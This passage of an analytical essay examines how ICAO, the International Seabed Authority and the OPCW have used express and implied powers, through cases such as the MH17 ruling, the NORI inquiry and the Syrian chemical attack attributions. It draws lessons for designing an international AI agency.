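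Almost every government agreed to an audit, though no duty like the one in the NPT required them to. Pressure from other governments helps explain why. In 2006 the heads of aviation authorities agreed that ICAO should publish audit results online with each state's consent. They also agreed that it should name the states that had not consented by March 2008, by which time refusal would have looked like an admission of safety problems.

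An unfavourable ICAO audit can lead other governments to restrict a country's airlines, as happened to Thailand in 2015. Early that year, ICAO's auditors found serious weaknesses in how Thailand certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, ICAO put a public warning on its website in June, and the United States downgraded Thailand's rating in December. Thailand reorganised its aviation authority and recertified its airlines, and ICAO removed the warning in October 2017. ICAO had no power to ground Thai aircraft, but its finding mattered because other governments already controlled access to their own airports.

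An AI agency could likewise audit national regulators instead of laboratories. Its staff would check whether a regulator employs people who can test a large model, whether it has the legal power to stop a release, and whether it has ever used that power. They would need few trade secrets and no model weights, so governments might accept these audits more readily than data-centre inspections. But an audit could easily miss a training run that a company had hidden from its regulator or that the government was running itself.

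### Security and environmental standards

The Council adopted an Annex on security in 1974, after several years of frequent hijackings. Hijacking is not on the list in Article 37, but few would deny that it concerns the safety of air navigation. ICAO began security audits in 2002, after the September 2001 attacks, again with the agreement of the states concerned. It keeps most of the findings confidential because attackers could use a published list of an airport's weak points.

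The environment fits less naturally within the objectives in Article 44. None of the nine mentions it, and the nearest are efficient air transport and the development of "all aspects" of civil aeronautics. In 1971 the Council still adopted limits on aircraft noise, which disturbs people on the ground but does not make a flight less safe. The limits caused little legal trouble, probably because a common standard for new aircraft suited manufacturers and governments better than dozens of national ones.

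The carbon offset scheme was much more controversial. In 2016 the Assembly decided that if emissions from international flights rose above a baseline, airlines should offset the excess by buying credits from projects that cut emissions elsewhere. The Council put the detailed rules into a new volume of the environmental Annex in 2018. Until the end of 2026, states could choose whether to take part in the offsetting. From 2027 the scheme is due to cover flights between all states except those with small shares of world traffic and certain poor, island or landlocked countries.

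China, India and Russia recorded reservations in 2016. They objected mainly that charging for growth is unfair because it places the largest burden on countries whose airlines are still expanding, even though airlines from richer countries produced most of the earlier emissions. They wanted the scheme to reflect the principle in the UN's climate treaties that developed countries should do more.

Another objection is that ICAO lacks the power to require the purchase of credits, because Article 37 covers air navigation and buying a credit from a forestry project does not change how anyone flies or builds an aircraft. Supporters can reply that in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 industrialised countries agreed to limit aviation emissions by working through ICAO. This shows that many governments considered aviation emissions to be ICAO's responsibility, but the Protocol did not amend the Chicago Convention,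 and not all of ICAO's members had accepted the Protocol's targets. The objection seems weak against limits on engine emissions and fairly strong against a duty to buy credits.

The right to file a difference makes the legal question less urgent, because a government that thinks the Council has gone too far can notify ICAO instead of asking a court to annul the standard. Governments that want stricter rules can also file differences, as European Union members did over the offset rules in 2018 because the Union had its own emissions trading law. This supports giving an AI agency a broad list of subjects and giving states a right to opt out, although the states with the most dangerous models could then opt out as well.

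### The Qatar appeals

Article 84 gives the Council an express power to decide disputes. If two or more states cannot settle a disagreement about the interpretation or application of the Convention or its Annexes by negotiation, any of them can take it to the Council. Parties to the dispute may not vote. The loser can appeal to a tribunal that the parties agree on or to the International Court of Justice, which took over this role from its predecessor.

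If an airline ignores a final decision, Article 87 requires every member state to close its airspace to that airline. If a state is in default, the Assembly must suspend its vote. Few international bodies have such powers on paper, and it is odd that the drafters gave them to a council of state representatives, who take instructions from their governments and need not be lawyers.

In June 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates broke off relations with Qatar and closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft. Qatar brought the dispute to the ICAO Council. The four states replied that the real dispute was about Qatar's alleged support for terrorism and interference in their affairs. They said closing their airspace was a lawful countermeasure, meaning a breach of duty that is permitted in response to another state's earlier breach. On this view, the Council could not decide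 the case without ruling on matters far outside aviation.

The Council rejected the objection in 2018, and the states appealed to the ICJ. All four brought *Appeal relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council under Article 84* (2018). All except Saudi Arabia also brought *Appeal relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council under Article II*, which arose from a parallel claim under a 1944 agreement on transit flights. The court had heard only one earlier appeal from the Council, which India brought against Pakistan. The case note *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council* (2021) points out that this appeal was also about preliminary objections.

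On 14 July 2020 the International Court upheld the Council's jurisdiction in both cases. It reasoned that a disagreement about overflight still concerns the Convention when it is part of a broader dispute. If raising a countermeasure as a defence removed the Council's jurisdiction, any respondent could avoid a ruling by choosing that defence. The Council could therefore consider matters outside civil aviation, but only to decide the dispute before it.

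The court treated ICAO more generously than it had treated the WHO in 1996, probably because Article 84 expressly required ICAO's Council to decide disputes, and the Council had to deal with matters outside aviation to do so. The WHO had no express power to decide legal disputes.

The appellants had also complained that the Council voted by secret ballot, without deliberating or giving reasons. The court found no fundamental unfairness, since it could answer the questions of jurisdiction itself. But it said it could deal with future appeals better if the Council gave its reasons. The Gulf states ended the blockade in January 2021, and the Council never ruled on whether closing the airspace had been lawful.

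### The ruling on Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a surface-to-air missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. The victims came from 17 countries and included 80 children, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Statement by the Joint Investigation Team Member States* (2026). Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia before the Council in March 2022. They relied on Article 3 bis, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. ICAO's members adopted this article as an amendment to the Convention in 1984, the year after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner.

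The Council upheld its own jurisdiction in March 2023. Wong and Dreyfus (2023) welcomed the decision on Australia's behalf in *ICAO Council decision jurisdiction MH17 legal proceedings*. Russia later withdrew from the proceedings. On 12 May 2025 the Council found the claims "well founded in fact and in law". ICAO described this as the first time the Council had ruled on the merits of a dispute between member states, after nearly eighty years with the power to do so. It also promised a written decision with reasons, as the court had recommended in 2020, and the Council issued one on 30 June.

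Russia appealed to the International Court on 18 September 2025. It mainly argues that the Convention excludes armed conflicts because, under Article 89, the Convention does not affect states' "freedom of action" in case of war. On that reading, the Council would have had no dispute under the Convention to decide. Russia's alternative arguments, as listed by the American Society of International Law (ASIL), concern the standard of proof, the handling of evidence, the attribution of the attack to Russia, and the scope of the Council's decision-making power.

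The Council's reading of Article 89 was narrower. Pezzano (2026), in *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*, quotes the Council's statement that operations complying with the laws of war do not violate Article 3 bis. On that reading, a belligerent remains free to conduct lawful operations but not to shoot down airliners. Pezzano would go further and bar an aggressor from relying on Article 89 at all, because a state should not gain from a war it started. He concedes that this would be hard to apply here, since no authoritative body had determined that Russia was the aggressor in eastern Ukraine in 2014.

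Russia's argument has some support in the text. Article 89 has no exception for unlawful acts of war, and its first sentence covers all the provisions of the Convention. But Article 3 bis, which bans firing at civil aircraft, would do very little if it stopped applying whenever there was fighting, because that is when armies are most likely to fire missiles. The states that added it also chose to put it in a treaty whose disputes go to the Council.

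The case takes the Council further from ordinary aviation work than Qatar's did, because the Council had to judge a military attack, whereas the outside matters in Qatar's case came up in a defence to a claim about overflight. The Council can point to an express rule about weapons in Article 3 bis, which the WHO did not have. Whether it can order compensation is a harder question. Australia and the Netherlands asked it to order Russia to negotiate over reparations, but the Convention provides only for a decision and for the penalties in Articles 87 and 88. A power to order reparations would have to be implied from the power to decide.

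By late 2026 the appeal was still some way from judgment. In June a Russian official said that Russia had yet to file its main written argument and that oral hearings would come later, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti's *Россия будет добиваться отмены решения совета ИКАО по MH17* (2026). The state news agency Prime's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026) reports that on 5 November the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said that the case had reached the merits and that Russia was contesting the decision on nine legal, procedural and factual grounds. She also called the Council biased and under Western control. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia appeals UN court ruling over MH17* (2025) reports that Russia does not regard its appeal as recognition of the Council's acts.

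The court is also considering a related appeal. In January 2020 Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people, and Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom took the case to the Council. The ICJ's *Iran files an application against Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom* (2025) records Iran's appeal against the Council's decision of 17 March 2025 on jurisdiction. vLex's *Order (International Court of Justice)* shows that the court has since set time limits for a second round of written arguments.

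Zakharova also said that the Council's decision on MH17 was frozen, and Article 86 supports her claim. An appeal suspends most Council decisions until the court has ruled, so Russia currently faces no penalty under the Convention. However, if the Council decides that an international airline is not complying with the Convention, that decision remains in effect during an appeal unless the Council chooses otherwise.

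The drafters of an AI treaty would also need to decide whether an appeal suspends an order to pause a training run. If it did, a company could finish training while its government argued the case. If the order stayed in force, a mistaken one could leave expensive chips idle for years, since the MH17 appeal has already taken more than fourteen months. They could keep the order in force but require a first ruling within weeks. That would call for a standing panel of judges rather than a council of governments, since ICAO's Council took over three years to decide its first case on the merits.

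## The International Seabed Authority's written limit on its powers

The 1982 law of the sea convention specifies which unwritten powers the International Seabed Authority may claim. The Chicago Convention does not mention implied powers, so ICAO's officials had to work out whether they could run safety audits. The Authority, based in Kingston, Jamaica, controls mining in "the Area", the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction. States that join the law of the sea convention automatically become members of the Authority. It has 172 members, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), but the United States has never joined.

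### Article 157(2), phrase by phrase

The first sentence of Article 157(2), in the United Nations' *Part XI. Section 4. The Authority*, limits the Authority's powers and functions to "those expressly conferred upon it by this Convention". The second adds incidental powers, but only if they are consistent with the convention, "implicit in and necessary for" exercising the express powers, and concerned with activities in the Area.

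The list of express powers is long. Article 162 alone gives the Authority's Council of 36 member states 26 tasks. Some are narrow, such as proposing candidates for Secretary-General. Others are very wide, such as exercising "control over activities in the Area". Wide express powers leave the Authority with less need for incidental ones.

Because its incidental powers must be consistent with the convention, the Authority cannot use them to bypass it. If the convention sets a procedure for approving a mining plan, the Council cannot claim an incidental power to use a different one.

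The words "implicit in" tie each incidental power to an express power, so a measure is not justified merely because it would serve the Authority's general purpose of managing seabed minerals for humankind. Judge Hackworth proposed a similar test in his 1949 dissent. His colleagues did not accept it, but the drafters later put roughly the same test into the treaty. The clause also leaves little room for the International Court's 1962 presumption, which requires only that an act be appropriate for one of the organisation's purposes.

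The convention does not define "necessary". The word could mean that, without the incidental power, the Authority cannot use its express power at all, or only that it cannot use that power properly.

The last condition limits incidental powers to activities in the Area, which Article 1 defines as exploring for and exploiting the Area's resources. For this purpose, resources are minerals. The Authority therefore cannot claim an incidental power over fishing or submarine cables, even where they interfere with mining.

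Article 176, which grants the Authority international legal personality, has no such conditions. The Authority's 1999 headquarters agreement with Jamaica shows the difference. Article 176 made the Authority capable of being a party to a treaty. But the Council's express power to make agreements covers only the UN and other international organisations, not states. The power to sign this one was presumably incidental to having a seat in Jamaica, and it is hard to see how anyone could have objected to its use.

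### The states that wanted the limit

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, called for an "agency with adequate powers" over the ocean floor (quoted in Aline Jaeckel's chapter on the Authority). Governments then argued for years about which powers the agency should have.

Developing countries, negotiating as the Group of 77, wanted an Authority that would control every stage of mining and have its own mining company, the Enterprise. Some, which exported copper or cobalt from mines on land, also wanted the Authority to limit seabed production. The United States and other industrial countries, whose companies had the technology, wanted something closer to a licensing office. They feared that an Assembly in which every state had one vote would use vague powers to refuse permits or attach costly conditions.

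Article 157(2) seems to be a compromise between the two groups. The express list and the strict conditions protected mining companies from an Authority that might keep expanding its role. The incidental powers meant the Authority would not need a treaty amendment for every practical step.

This did not satisfy the United States, which voted against the convention in 1982. It objected mainly to express provisions, including limits on production and compulsory transfer of mining technology, and to the lack of a guaranteed American seat on the Council. Most other industrial countries also stayed out.

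The 1994 Implementation Agreement, which changed the seabed rules so that the industrial countries would join, met most of their objections. It removed the production limits and compulsory technology transfers. It let the main groups of states on the Council, such as the big investors in seabed mining, block most important decisions. It also reduced the Assembly's independence by requiring it to act on the Council's recommendations where both organs have competence. But it repeated the clause on express and incidental powers almost word for word. The industrial countries evidently thought that changing the list of specific powers mattered more than changing this general clause.

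### The Seabed Disputes Chamber

The Seabed Disputes Chamber consists of eleven judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in Hamburg. Unlike the International Court of Justice, it can hear a case that a private company brings against an international organisation. Article 187 covers disputes between the Authority and its contractors, the companies and state bodies that hold its exploration contracts.

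Under Article 189, the judges in such a case have no jurisdiction over how the Authority exercises its discretionary powers, and they may never substitute their own discretion for the Authority's. They also may not declare one of its rules invalid. They may decide that applying a rule to a particular contractor breaks its contract or the convention, hear claims of "excess of jurisdiction or misuse of power", and award damages.

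A company can therefore argue only in its own case that the Authority has gone beyond Article 157(2). If the Council adopted a regulation beyond its powers, the judges could stop the Authority from applying it in one contractor's case after another without ever striking it down.

The advisory procedure is wider in one respect, because Article 189 leaves the judges free to discuss the validity of rules in their opinions. Under Article 191, the Assembly or the Council may ask the Chamber for an opinion on legal questions within the scope of their activities. Under Article 159, a quarter of the members, 43 at present, can demand an opinion on whether a proposal before the Assembly conforms with the convention, and the Assembly must then postpone its vote. Members have no similar right to postpone a vote in the Council, which makes most of the Authority's important decisions.

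### Pausing mining applications

No one has yet mined the Area commercially, and the Authority has not finished the rules for doing so. By the end of July 2026, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or "precautionary pause", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, because scientists know too little about life on the deep seabed.

The convention lets the Council issue emergency orders to prevent serious harm from operations, and refuse to open particular areas to mining where "substantial evidence" shows a risk of serious harm. It does not expressly let the Authority declare a general pause. Supporters of a pause can argue that a power to wait is implicit in the Authority's duties to write rules and protect the marine environment, and that it is necessary because the Authority could hardly control mining without rules for it. Opponents can reply that the drafters specified when the Authority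 may stop mining, so a pause across the whole Area, without evidence about any particular part, is inconsistent with the convention.

The 1994 Agreement strengthens the opponents' case. Under its "two-year rule", a state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract can ask the Council to finish the rules within two years. ICAS's *Can Multilateralism Survive Deep Seabed Mining Race?* says this obliges the Authority to consider applications even if the rules are unfinished. Under the Agreement itself, the Council must go further and "consider and provisionally approve" a pending application. Nauru invoked the two-year rule in 2021, and the deadline passed in July 2023.

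Council members have disagreed about whether "consider" permits refusal. It probably does, at least when an applicant cannot show how it would protect the marine environment, since otherwise the word would add nothing. But the two-year rule is meant to prevent unfinished rules from blocking miners. Refusing every application because the rules are unfinished would defeat that purpose, so an incidental power to do so would fail the test of consistency.

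The Council could not safely delay a decision either. Under the 1994 Agreement, it normally has 60 days to decide on a plan recommended by its expert body, the Legal and Technical Commission. If it does not decide in time, the plan counts as approved. Rejecting the plan takes a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of the Council's voting groups.

The Authority has not had to test any of this. In 2023 the Council declared that commercial mining should not go ahead without rules, and agreed to discuss the meaning of the two-year rule if an application arrived. In July 2026 African members were still asking for inspection standards to be ready before the first application. Mining has been paused in practice, but the Authority has not claimed a power to impose a pause. The Council must adopt the mining rules by consensus, meaning without any formal objection, so any one of its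 36 members can prolong the negotiations. Article 157(2) does not prevent this, because the Council does not exercise a power by failing to agree on a rule.

Some members have tried to work through the Assembly, which has an express power to set general policies. In July 2025 it discussed Chile's proposal for a general policy on the marine environment, but members disagreed about the Assembly's role. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) reported that a year later the Assembly continued work on a draft decision about having adequate science before making decisions. Even if adopted, such a policy could not override the two-year rule, because the Assembly's policies must conform with the convention.

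The delay also harms the Authority. Völkerrechtsblog's *Call to Adopt the Rules on Deep Seabed Mining in July 2025* (2025) argues for adopting the rules quickly, partly because the United States would not wait indefinitely. By then an American company had already turned to its own government.

### Contractors who apply to the United States

The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, owns Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining. Both have contracts with the Authority to explore for nodules, lumps of metal-rich rock, in the Pacific. Another subsidiary, The Metals Company USA, has applied to the American ocean agency for permits under a 1980 US law. It began the process in 2025, the year President Trump ordered federal agencies to make seabed mining easier. According to Antsygina, in *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted*, the areas it applied for overlap substantially with those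 of the two contractors.

The Authority has no direct power over the United States or over the American company, which has no contract with it. But it has contracts with the sister companies, and in July 2025 the Council ordered an inquiry into whether any contractors were breaking their obligations. The resulting lawsuit is the first any contractor has brought before the Chamber.

ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026) traces the dispute to January 2026, when the Secretary-General sent a circular with questions to all 21 contractors. All answered that they had nothing to report, but NORI added that the convention gave the Secretary-General no active supervisory role and that the circular was ultra vires. In March the Secretary-General sent NORI three more questions from the Commission, including whether it had shared exploration data with anyone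 outside its contract. NORI asked for the legal basis and the procedure, received no substantive answer, and sued in June.

By the hearing in July, NORI had narrowed its case. It accepted that the Authority had discretion to request information and to identify a contractor as needing attention, and objected mainly to how the Authority had used that discretion. The Authority relied on its express power under Article 153 to secure compliance and on a clause in NORI's contract that requires contractors to supply information. It also cited its incidental powers, but hardly needed them given the other two grounds.

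The Authority argued that Article 189 barred the case because deciding what to ask a contractor is discretionary. The judges rejected this argument on 18 July. They held that observing due process is "extraneous" to discretion, so they could review the procedure without reviewing the decision to investigate. They refused to suspend the inquiry but unanimously ordered the Authority to explain its procedure and questions well enough for NORI to answer meaningfully. They made a parallel order in the Tongan company's case.

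The distinction is less clear than the judges suggested, since an investigator who must explain its questions has less freedom to ask them. But the Council had promised due process in March, and a court that holds an organisation to its promise is not really substituting its own judgment. Antsygina regards the ruling as a lasting gain for all contractors, but notes that the judges could still change their view of their jurisdiction when they decide the merits.

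To keep the case out of court, the Authority said that NORI's complaints concerned the Authority's compliance powers rather than "activities in the Area". That argument could cause it trouble later, because Article 157(2) allows incidental powers only with respect to those activities. The Authority can say that a complaint about an inquiry is different from the inquiry itself, but the further it separates the inquiry from exploration and mining, the harder it becomes to justify any part of the inquiry as incidental. The judges avoided the problem by treating fair procedure as part of carrying out an exploration contract properly.

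NORI's contract was due to expire on 22 July. Under the 1994 Agreement, a contractor is entitled to an extension if it has tried in good faith to prepare for mining but could not finish for reasons beyond its control. The International Seabed Authority's *Decision of the Council relating to the reports of the Chair* (2026) records that every contractor applying for an extension had mentioned the lack of mining rules. Contractors can therefore cite the unfinished negotiations as a reason to keep their contracts.

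Costa Rica and Chile wanted the Council to consider a contractor's record of compliance when it decided on extensions. Many other members wanted to handle compliance and extensions separately, and the Council gave NORI another five years. On 24 July it added that approving extensions did not limit what the Authority might later do about the inquiry's findings. The Council gave the Commission until the end of the first part of the 2027 session to explain the procedure, and the contractors until the end of the second part to reply.

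If the inquiry finds a breach, the Authority has an express power to suspend or terminate a contract, but only for serious, persistent and wilful violations of fundamental terms. It would also have to connect NORI with a separate company's permit applications. Each subsidiary is a separate legal person, much as the Tin Council was separate from its members. Antsygina notes that one of the judges, Kriangsak Kittichaisaree, has suggested that NORI may have misused this separation to evade treaty obligations. If NORI passed on its exploration data, the Authority could complain about NORI's own conduct without having to treat the companies as one.

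None of this would stop a company that has never dealt with the Authority. The NUS Centre for International Law, writing about an applicant called Deep Sea Minerals Corp., concludes that the Authority is "effectively sidelined" when a company has no contract or sponsoring state. The Authority can ask its members not to cooperate with such a company, and it can ask the Chamber for an advisory opinion. The International Seabed Authority's *Consideration of a request for an advisory opinion* (2026) put such a request on the Assembly's agenda, about the legal implications of seabed activities by states outside the convention. The question seems closer to the Authority's work than nuclear weapons were to the WHO's, because the mining would take place in the Area. But in July members did not agree to send the request, and the Assembly asked Malta to lead work on collecting their views.

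Meanwhile, conservation groups sued the US ocean agency in September for certifying the company's exploration application without publishing the relevant documents, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The company expects a decision on both its exploration licence and its mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

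### Whether the clause has restrained the Authority

A smaller dispute, about naming contractors, is the best test so far of the word "necessary". In 2024 the Commission wrote criteria for publicly identifying contractors that had ignored the Council's concerns or answered them badly. It acknowledged that the convention, the 1994 Agreement and the regulations gave no "express legal basis" for naming a contractor that had not been found in breach.

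Naming a contractor publicly is therefore lawful only if it is an incidental power. It is plausibly implicit in the Council's express duty to supervise how contractors carry out the rules. It is harder to say whether naming is necessary, because the Secretary-General already writes privately to contractors and their sponsoring states. On a strict reading of "necessary", the option of writing privately rules out naming. On the looser reading of "essential" from *Reparation for Injuries*, naming would be justified if private letters had repeatedly failed.

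No court has chosen between these readings. In NORI's case, the company claimed a right not to suffer ultra vires acts, but the judges did not need to decide whether that right was plausible because its due process claim was enough. The Council has continued the practice, and in July 2026 it welcomed the naming of contractors and asked for it to appear in the Secretary-General's annual reports.

The clause has probably made the Authority more careful about its reasons. Its Commission looked for an express basis and admitted that it could not find one, which the staff of an organisation with a vaguer treaty might not have bothered to do. But there is little sign that the clause has stopped the Authority from doing anything it wanted to do. Most of the argument has been about how far the express powers extend and what procedure the Authority must follow when it uses them, rather than about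 the meaning of "necessary".

The judges may also rely on purpose when they interpret the Authority's express powers. In July they said that the principle of common heritage, under which the Area and its minerals belong to humankind as a whole, informs the interpretation of every provision on activities there. If that principle leads them to read "control" broadly, the Authority will rarely need an incidental power, and the conditions in the second sentence of Article 157(2) will rarely apply.

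Specific provisions have limited the Authority much more clearly than the general clause has. The two-year rule weakens the case for a general pause, the need for consensus delays the mining rules, and the threshold for termination protects NORI's contract. The general clause would do little to restrain an AI agency unless the agency's list of powers were similarly detailed. Such detail can also be a weakness, since the Authority's strongest powers against a contractor depend on a contract, and the American applicant has proceeded without one.

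## The chemical weapons organisation's disputed power to name attackers

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks that states obey the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Convention took effect in 1997 and bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons. Unlike the law of the sea convention, it has no general clause on incidental powers. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted to have its staff identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. No article of the Convention expressly gives the staff that task, and Russia has never accepted that the vote was lawful.

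### Article VIII

Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention establishes the OPCW and serves as its constitution. Paragraph 48 gives the organisation the legal capacity, privileges and immunities it needs for its functions. These apply on a member's territory and anywhere else under its "jurisdiction or control", which would include land its army occupies. Paragraph 50 leaves the details to agreements with the Netherlands, as host, and with the other members.

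Paragraph 34 of Article VIII lets the OPCW make agreements with states and international organisations. It could hardly do this without international legal personality, although the article does not mention it.

The OPCW has three organs. All 193 member states sit in the Conference of the States Parties, the principal organ. The Executive Council has 41 members, and the Technical Secretariat consists of the Director-General, the inspectors and other staff. Much of the argument since 2018 has been about whether the Conference could give the Secretariat the job of naming attackers.

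### The end of the UN investigation

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, and surrendered the stockpile it had declared. Chemical attacks continued. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission could establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon and which chemical it was, but its mandate did not include identifying the attacker.

In August 2015 the UN Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run jointly by the UN and the OPCW, to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. It blamed Syrian forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. It also blamed the Islamic State group for attacks in two places. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed an extension, and the investigation ended in November 2017, according to *Strengthening global regimes* (2020), a report by SIPRI, a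 peace research institute in Stockholm.

After that, the Fact-Finding Mission could still confirm an attack, but no international body was responsible for identifying the attacker and publishing its finding. The OPCW's Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, called this a "major gap", according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*. In March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned three people in the English city of Salisbury. In April, after a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons.

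### The vote in June 2018

On 29 May eleven countries asked for a special session of the Conference. Such a session needs the support of a third of the members. Britain submitted a draft decision with 30 co-sponsors. The Conference rejected five amendments and adopted the draft on 27 June by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions, as SIPRI reports.

When consensus fails, Article VIII requires two-thirds of the members present and voting. Abstentions do not count, so 71 votes would have been enough, and Russia's objection that 111 of the 193 members had not voted in favour does not matter under that rule. The International Court made a more serious point in the WHO's case, that a procedurally correct vote cannot give an organisation a power it lacks.

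The OPCW's decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) requires the Secretariat, in paragraph 10, to "put in place arrangements to identify the perpetrators" of chemical attacks in Syria. This covers attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission considered at least likely and on which the Joint Investigative Mechanism had not reported. Paragraph 20, on attacks in other countries, is more limited. The Director-General may provide experts to help identify the attackers only if the state investigating an attack on its own territory asks for them.

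### Russia's objections and the text

The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018) argues that no organ of the OPCW has a mandate to attribute responsibility for breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the ministry's view, creating one would require an amendment under Article XV, because a vote of the Conference would impose commitments that members did not accept when they signed. The ministry adds that only the Security Council may coerce states, and that attribution is a major element of that power.

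The argument about amendments matters because a single opposing vote defeats an amendment. If Russia is right, it could have blocked attribution in The Hague as it did in New York. Ecuador also wanted consensus for any decision that implied an amendment.

The decision's supporters can rely on paragraph 20 of Article VIII, which requires the Conference to "review compliance" with the Convention and act to promote its object and purpose. The Convention forbids members to use chemical weapons, and the Conference can hardly review whether Syria has obeyed that ban without asking whether Syria carried out the attacks. Paragraph 37 also requires the Secretariat to perform functions that the Conference delegates to it.

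The decision also cites paragraph 26 of *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*, in the Chemical Weapons Convention's annex on verification. The paragraph requires inspectors to report any information they collect that might identify a weapon's origin. This is the closest the Convention comes to mentioning attribution, but it supports the decision less than it appears to. The maker of a weapon may not be the one who used it. Inspectors must report such information if they come across it, but the paragraph does not give them a mandate to look for culprits. It also applies to investigations that begin under Articles IX or X, whereas the Fact-Finding Mission's work on Douma rested on an agreement with the Syrian government.

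Orakhelashvili (2020), in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties*, makes a more careful case against the decision than Russia did. He accepts that the OPCW's tasks are broad, that attribution is not obviously outside them, and that the Conference might have been able to set up its own investigative body. But he thinks it could not give attribution to the Secretariat, whose role is technical and supporting. Paragraph 40 of Article VIII requires the Secretariat to take unresolved doubts about compliance to the Council, and in his view the 2018 decision reverses this by sending the doubts back to the Secretariat.

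This objection has some force, since an organ cannot use delegation to rewrite the treaty. But paragraph 37 does not restrict delegation to technical tasks, and finding out which aircraft dropped a bomb is fairly technical work. The decision also requires the Secretariat to report to the Council, the organ named in paragraph 40, so the Council still learns of the doubts.

Two of Orakhelashvili's other arguments are weaker. He says that verification concerns the possession of chemical weapons rather than their use, although a whole part of the verification annex deals with alleged use. He also argues that the OPCW did not consider attribution essential during earlier attacks, but his example is Iraq in the early 1990s, before the OPCW existed.

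### The decision under the court's tests

The opinion in the WHO's case is the best authority for Russia, because the judges separated a weapon's effects from the legality of using it. But unlike the WHO's doctors, the OPCW's inspectors need to know who carried out an attack. If a rebel group made the sarin itself, the government's declaration may be complete, but if a government that claims to have given up its sarin drops a sarin bomb, its declaration was false and there may be more sarin to find. The 2018 decision includes this inference about Syria. Orakhelashvili uses the same connection to object that verification should establish possession first. But inspectors could not find a hidden stockpile by checking only the declared one, and an attack may be the first evidence of the hidden one.

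The same opinion's warning against encroachment applies less directly to the OPCW because it has a cooperation agreement with the UN but is not a specialised agency. More importantly, paragraph 36 of Article VIII requires the Executive Council to bring especially grave and urgent cases, including "relevant information and conclusions", to the General Assembly and the Security Council. The drafters evidently expected the OPCW to reach conclusions about compliance before the Security Council acted. Even Orakhelashvili concedes that establishing liability is not enforcement and does not belong to the Security Council alone.

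Attribution also has a good chance of counting as essential under the 1949 test. While the Joint Investigative Mechanism existed, Russia could have argued that the OPCW did not need to do the same work. That argument became harder to make once Russia had used its veto to end the Mechanism. Judge Hackworth would have been harder to persuade, because the annex already has a clause on the subject, which mentions the origin of weapons but not who used them.

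The 1962 presumption also favours the decision, because identifying attackers is an appropriate way to enforce a ban on attacks. Members would still have to pay even if the wrong organ had been chosen. Orakhelashvili answers that the OPCW's organs, unlike the UN's, are ranked, so money the Secretariat spends on attribution is not a valid expense. He thinks the Conference gave the staff a blank cheque, whereas the General Assembly had approved money for particular peacekeeping operations. But he also records that the Conference adopted a 2019 budget that provided for this work.

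The decision was probably within the OPCW's powers, mainly because the Convention expressly requires it to review compliance. The choice of the Secretariat to identify attackers is more open to doubt. The Convention lets the Conference or the Council ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion if the General Assembly agrees, but neither has asked for one on attribution.

### What the investigators found

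The Secretariat set up an Investigation and Identification Team, which began work in June 2019. Its first report (OPCW, 2020) covered three attacks on the Syrian town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian air force jets dropped sarin bombs on 24 and 30 March, affecting at least 16 and 60 people, and that a Syrian helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder through the roof of a hospital on 25 March, affecting at least 30. The team thought such attacks could only happen on orders from the highest levels of the armed forces, but could not establish the chain of command.

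The team said it could establish facts but could not convict anyone or make a final finding that Syria had broken the Convention, which was a matter for the OPCW's political organs and the UN. This partly answers the objection about organs, but the distinction is rather fine in practice, because once the team has found that a state's air force dropped sarin, little is left to decide about compliance.

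Syria refused the investigators access to the sites and to people and documents in the country. The investigators cited a 2013 Security Council resolution and Syria's duty under the Convention to cooperate with the OPCW in all its functions. Anyone who denied that attribution was one of those functions would also deny that the Convention duty applied. Without access, the team relied on interviews, samples, bomb fragments, expert advice and information from governments. An implied power is much more useful when its holder can exercise it from outside the country. The IAEA could not have made a special inspection of North Korea in this way.

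In 2021 the team attributed a chlorine attack on Saraqib in February 2018 to the Syrian air force, and in January 2023 it did the same for the Douma attack, which had killed 43 people. In 2024 it found that Islamic State had used mustard agent at Marea in 2015. The Russian Federation (2023) dismissed the Douma report as a compilation of old material from an illegitimate body.

### The suspension of Syria's rights

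In July 2020 the Executive Council voted to condemn the Ltamenah attacks, according to HSToday. It gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons it still had and the places where it had made and stored those used at Ltamenah. Syria did not do so.

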